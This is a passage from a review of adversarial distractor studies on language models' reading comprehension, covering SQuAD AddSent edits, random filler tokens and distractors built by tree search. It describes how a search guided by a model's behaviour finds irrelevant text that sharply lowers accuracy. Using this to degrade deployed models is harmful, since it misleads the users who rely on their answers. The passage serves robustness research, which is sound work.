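Unanswerable questions make the SQuAD 2.0 results harder to interpret. They make up 226 of the 442 questions, so a program that always declined to answer would score 51.1% before and after every edit. Eight of the 22 language models scored lower than that on the original passages. An edit can also make an unanswerable question answerable by supplying the missing fact, and a correct reply would then be counted as an error.

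Wu and colleagues asked people to answer 210 of the SQuAD 2.0 questions that encoder models had failed after the passages were edited, and people's answers matched the references on 86% of them. Of the other 29, about 26 were marked unanswerable in the dataset. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would have missed those with the original passages too, but they showed people only the edited ones, so no direct before-and-after comparison supports the claim that human performance stayed stable on these questions.

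Larger models usually scored higher, but their scores did not consistently drop less. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7-billion-parameter version lost the least on the SQuAD 1.1 questions and the most on the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Falcon-40B lost more than Falcon-7B on the SQuAD 1.1 questions but much less on the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters lost 11.8%, 12.1% and 15.6% on the SQuAD 1.1 questions. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, was among the least affected on both sets, but one model is too little evidence that scale solves the problem.

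Training on edited passages reduced DeBERTa's loss on the SQuAD 1.1 questions from 15.2% to 11.2%. Putting examples of edited passages in language models' prompts gave mixed results. OLMo-7B's loss on the same questions fell from 8.1% to 0.6%, but only because its score on the original passages dropped from 90.2 to 76.5.

### Steady averages and changed answers

All these losses are differences between two averages, so gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. If an added text makes a model fail five questions it used to get right and solve five it used to fail, accuracy stays the same although ten answers have changed.

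Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this in newer models than those in the AddSent results. They put 10,000 tokens of invented words made of random letters in front of questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test academic knowledge and reasoning; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions; and SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge. None is a reading comprehension benchmark, so the added text did not compete with a passage.

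A model's answer can change even when its input doesn't, so they asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. If sᵢ₀ is the share of correct answers to question i without the text and s̄ᵢ the share with it, the change for that question is

Δᵢ = s̄ᵢ − sᵢ₀

The ordinary average of Δᵢ shows whether accuracy rose or fell overall. Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, which counts gains and losses alike. The paper also reports the average fall on the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. Picking the worst questions after the fact would show a fall even if the added text had no effect, so the paper estimates how large instability and this average fall would be by chance and subtracts those amounts. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro in percentage points.

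| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Fall on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy hardly changed, but on the worst tenth of the questions its chance of answering correctly fell by about 16 points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest model without reasoning across the four benchmarks, and its average accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points.

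Different models failed on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between the changes in any two models was 0.00. A model was somewhat more likely to change its answer if it had been inconsistent without the added text, but this inconsistency didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. Adding even ten tokens of invented words had a measurable effect.

These results overstate the risk for models that write out their reasoning first, because Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible in the main tests. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its fall on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. Performance still fell on some questions, and additional reasoning did not always help.

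### Distractions found by search

Random text rarely lowers a current model's average score, but a search can find text that does. In *Adaptive Distraction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated coherent but irrelevant text with a tree search, which tries several versions and develops the most promising ones. The model's behavior guided the search, and the question and answer stayed the same. Across four benchmarks, the performance of mainstream language models fell by more than 45% on average. Distractions from fixed templates or search engines had a limited effect on the same generation of models.

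Wang and colleagues' method is the modern counterpart of AddAny, which built gibberish word by word until a model failed, but it is more realistic because the text must make sense. Bowman's objection to tests assembled from a model's own failures applies to both. The 45% loss shows how vulnerable the models are to someone who can try many distractors on them, but not how often they would fail on an ordinary document.

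Wang and colleagues found that changing the prompt helped little, but further training made the models considerably more resistant to distraction. This suggests that the failures are less permanent than the fundamental inability to keep reasoning consistent to which they attribute them. One of their training methods was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better responses over worse ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the same method made OLMo 3 less stable during its general training, so any benefit probably depends on having distractions in the training examples.

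### Outgrown, or moved elsewhere

The evidence that language models have outgrown the weakness is strongest for simple distractors. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the encoder models on the same altered passages, GPT-3.5's score fell far less. In the AddSent test by Wu and colleagues, people also failed most of the sampled questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so the model was probably less vulnerable than its score suggests. GPT-4o and the models of 2026 are even stronger, and long stretches of meaningless text barely change GPT-5.5's average accuracy.

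The argument that the weakness has moved relies on harder texts. GPT-4 lost 14.1 points of F1 when Bhuiya and colleagues added four paragraphs that formed false reasoning paths, and the misleading texts in *Lost in the Noise* more than halved Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on two multi-hop datasets. The Goldman Sachs passage shows that ordinary edits can also mislead a model. In each case, the model accepts something that nearly fits the question, the mistake Jia and Liang described.

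Other recent failures are less closely related to adversarial distractors. In a test by Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly answered only 12% of the questions about counterfactual passages, while the much smaller Mistral-7B got 52%. This suggests reliance on memorized knowledge, as do the lower scores on passages that had come to differ from a model's training text. Changing an answer after a string of invented words is a separate kind of failure, because the words contain nothing that could be mistaken for an answer.

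Testing whether the same text misleads other models helps distinguish a shared weakness from a quirk of one model. AddSent's sentences misled other models, as did the edits that Wu and colleagues selected with encoder models and then gave to language models. AddAny's word sequences mostly worked only on the model they were made for, and the flips in *The Illusion of Robustness* were almost unrelated across models. The evidence that near matches still mislead models is therefore stronger than the evidence that models are generally unable to ignore irrelevant text. The main gap in the near-match evidence is that the tests of edited passages included no model stronger than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.
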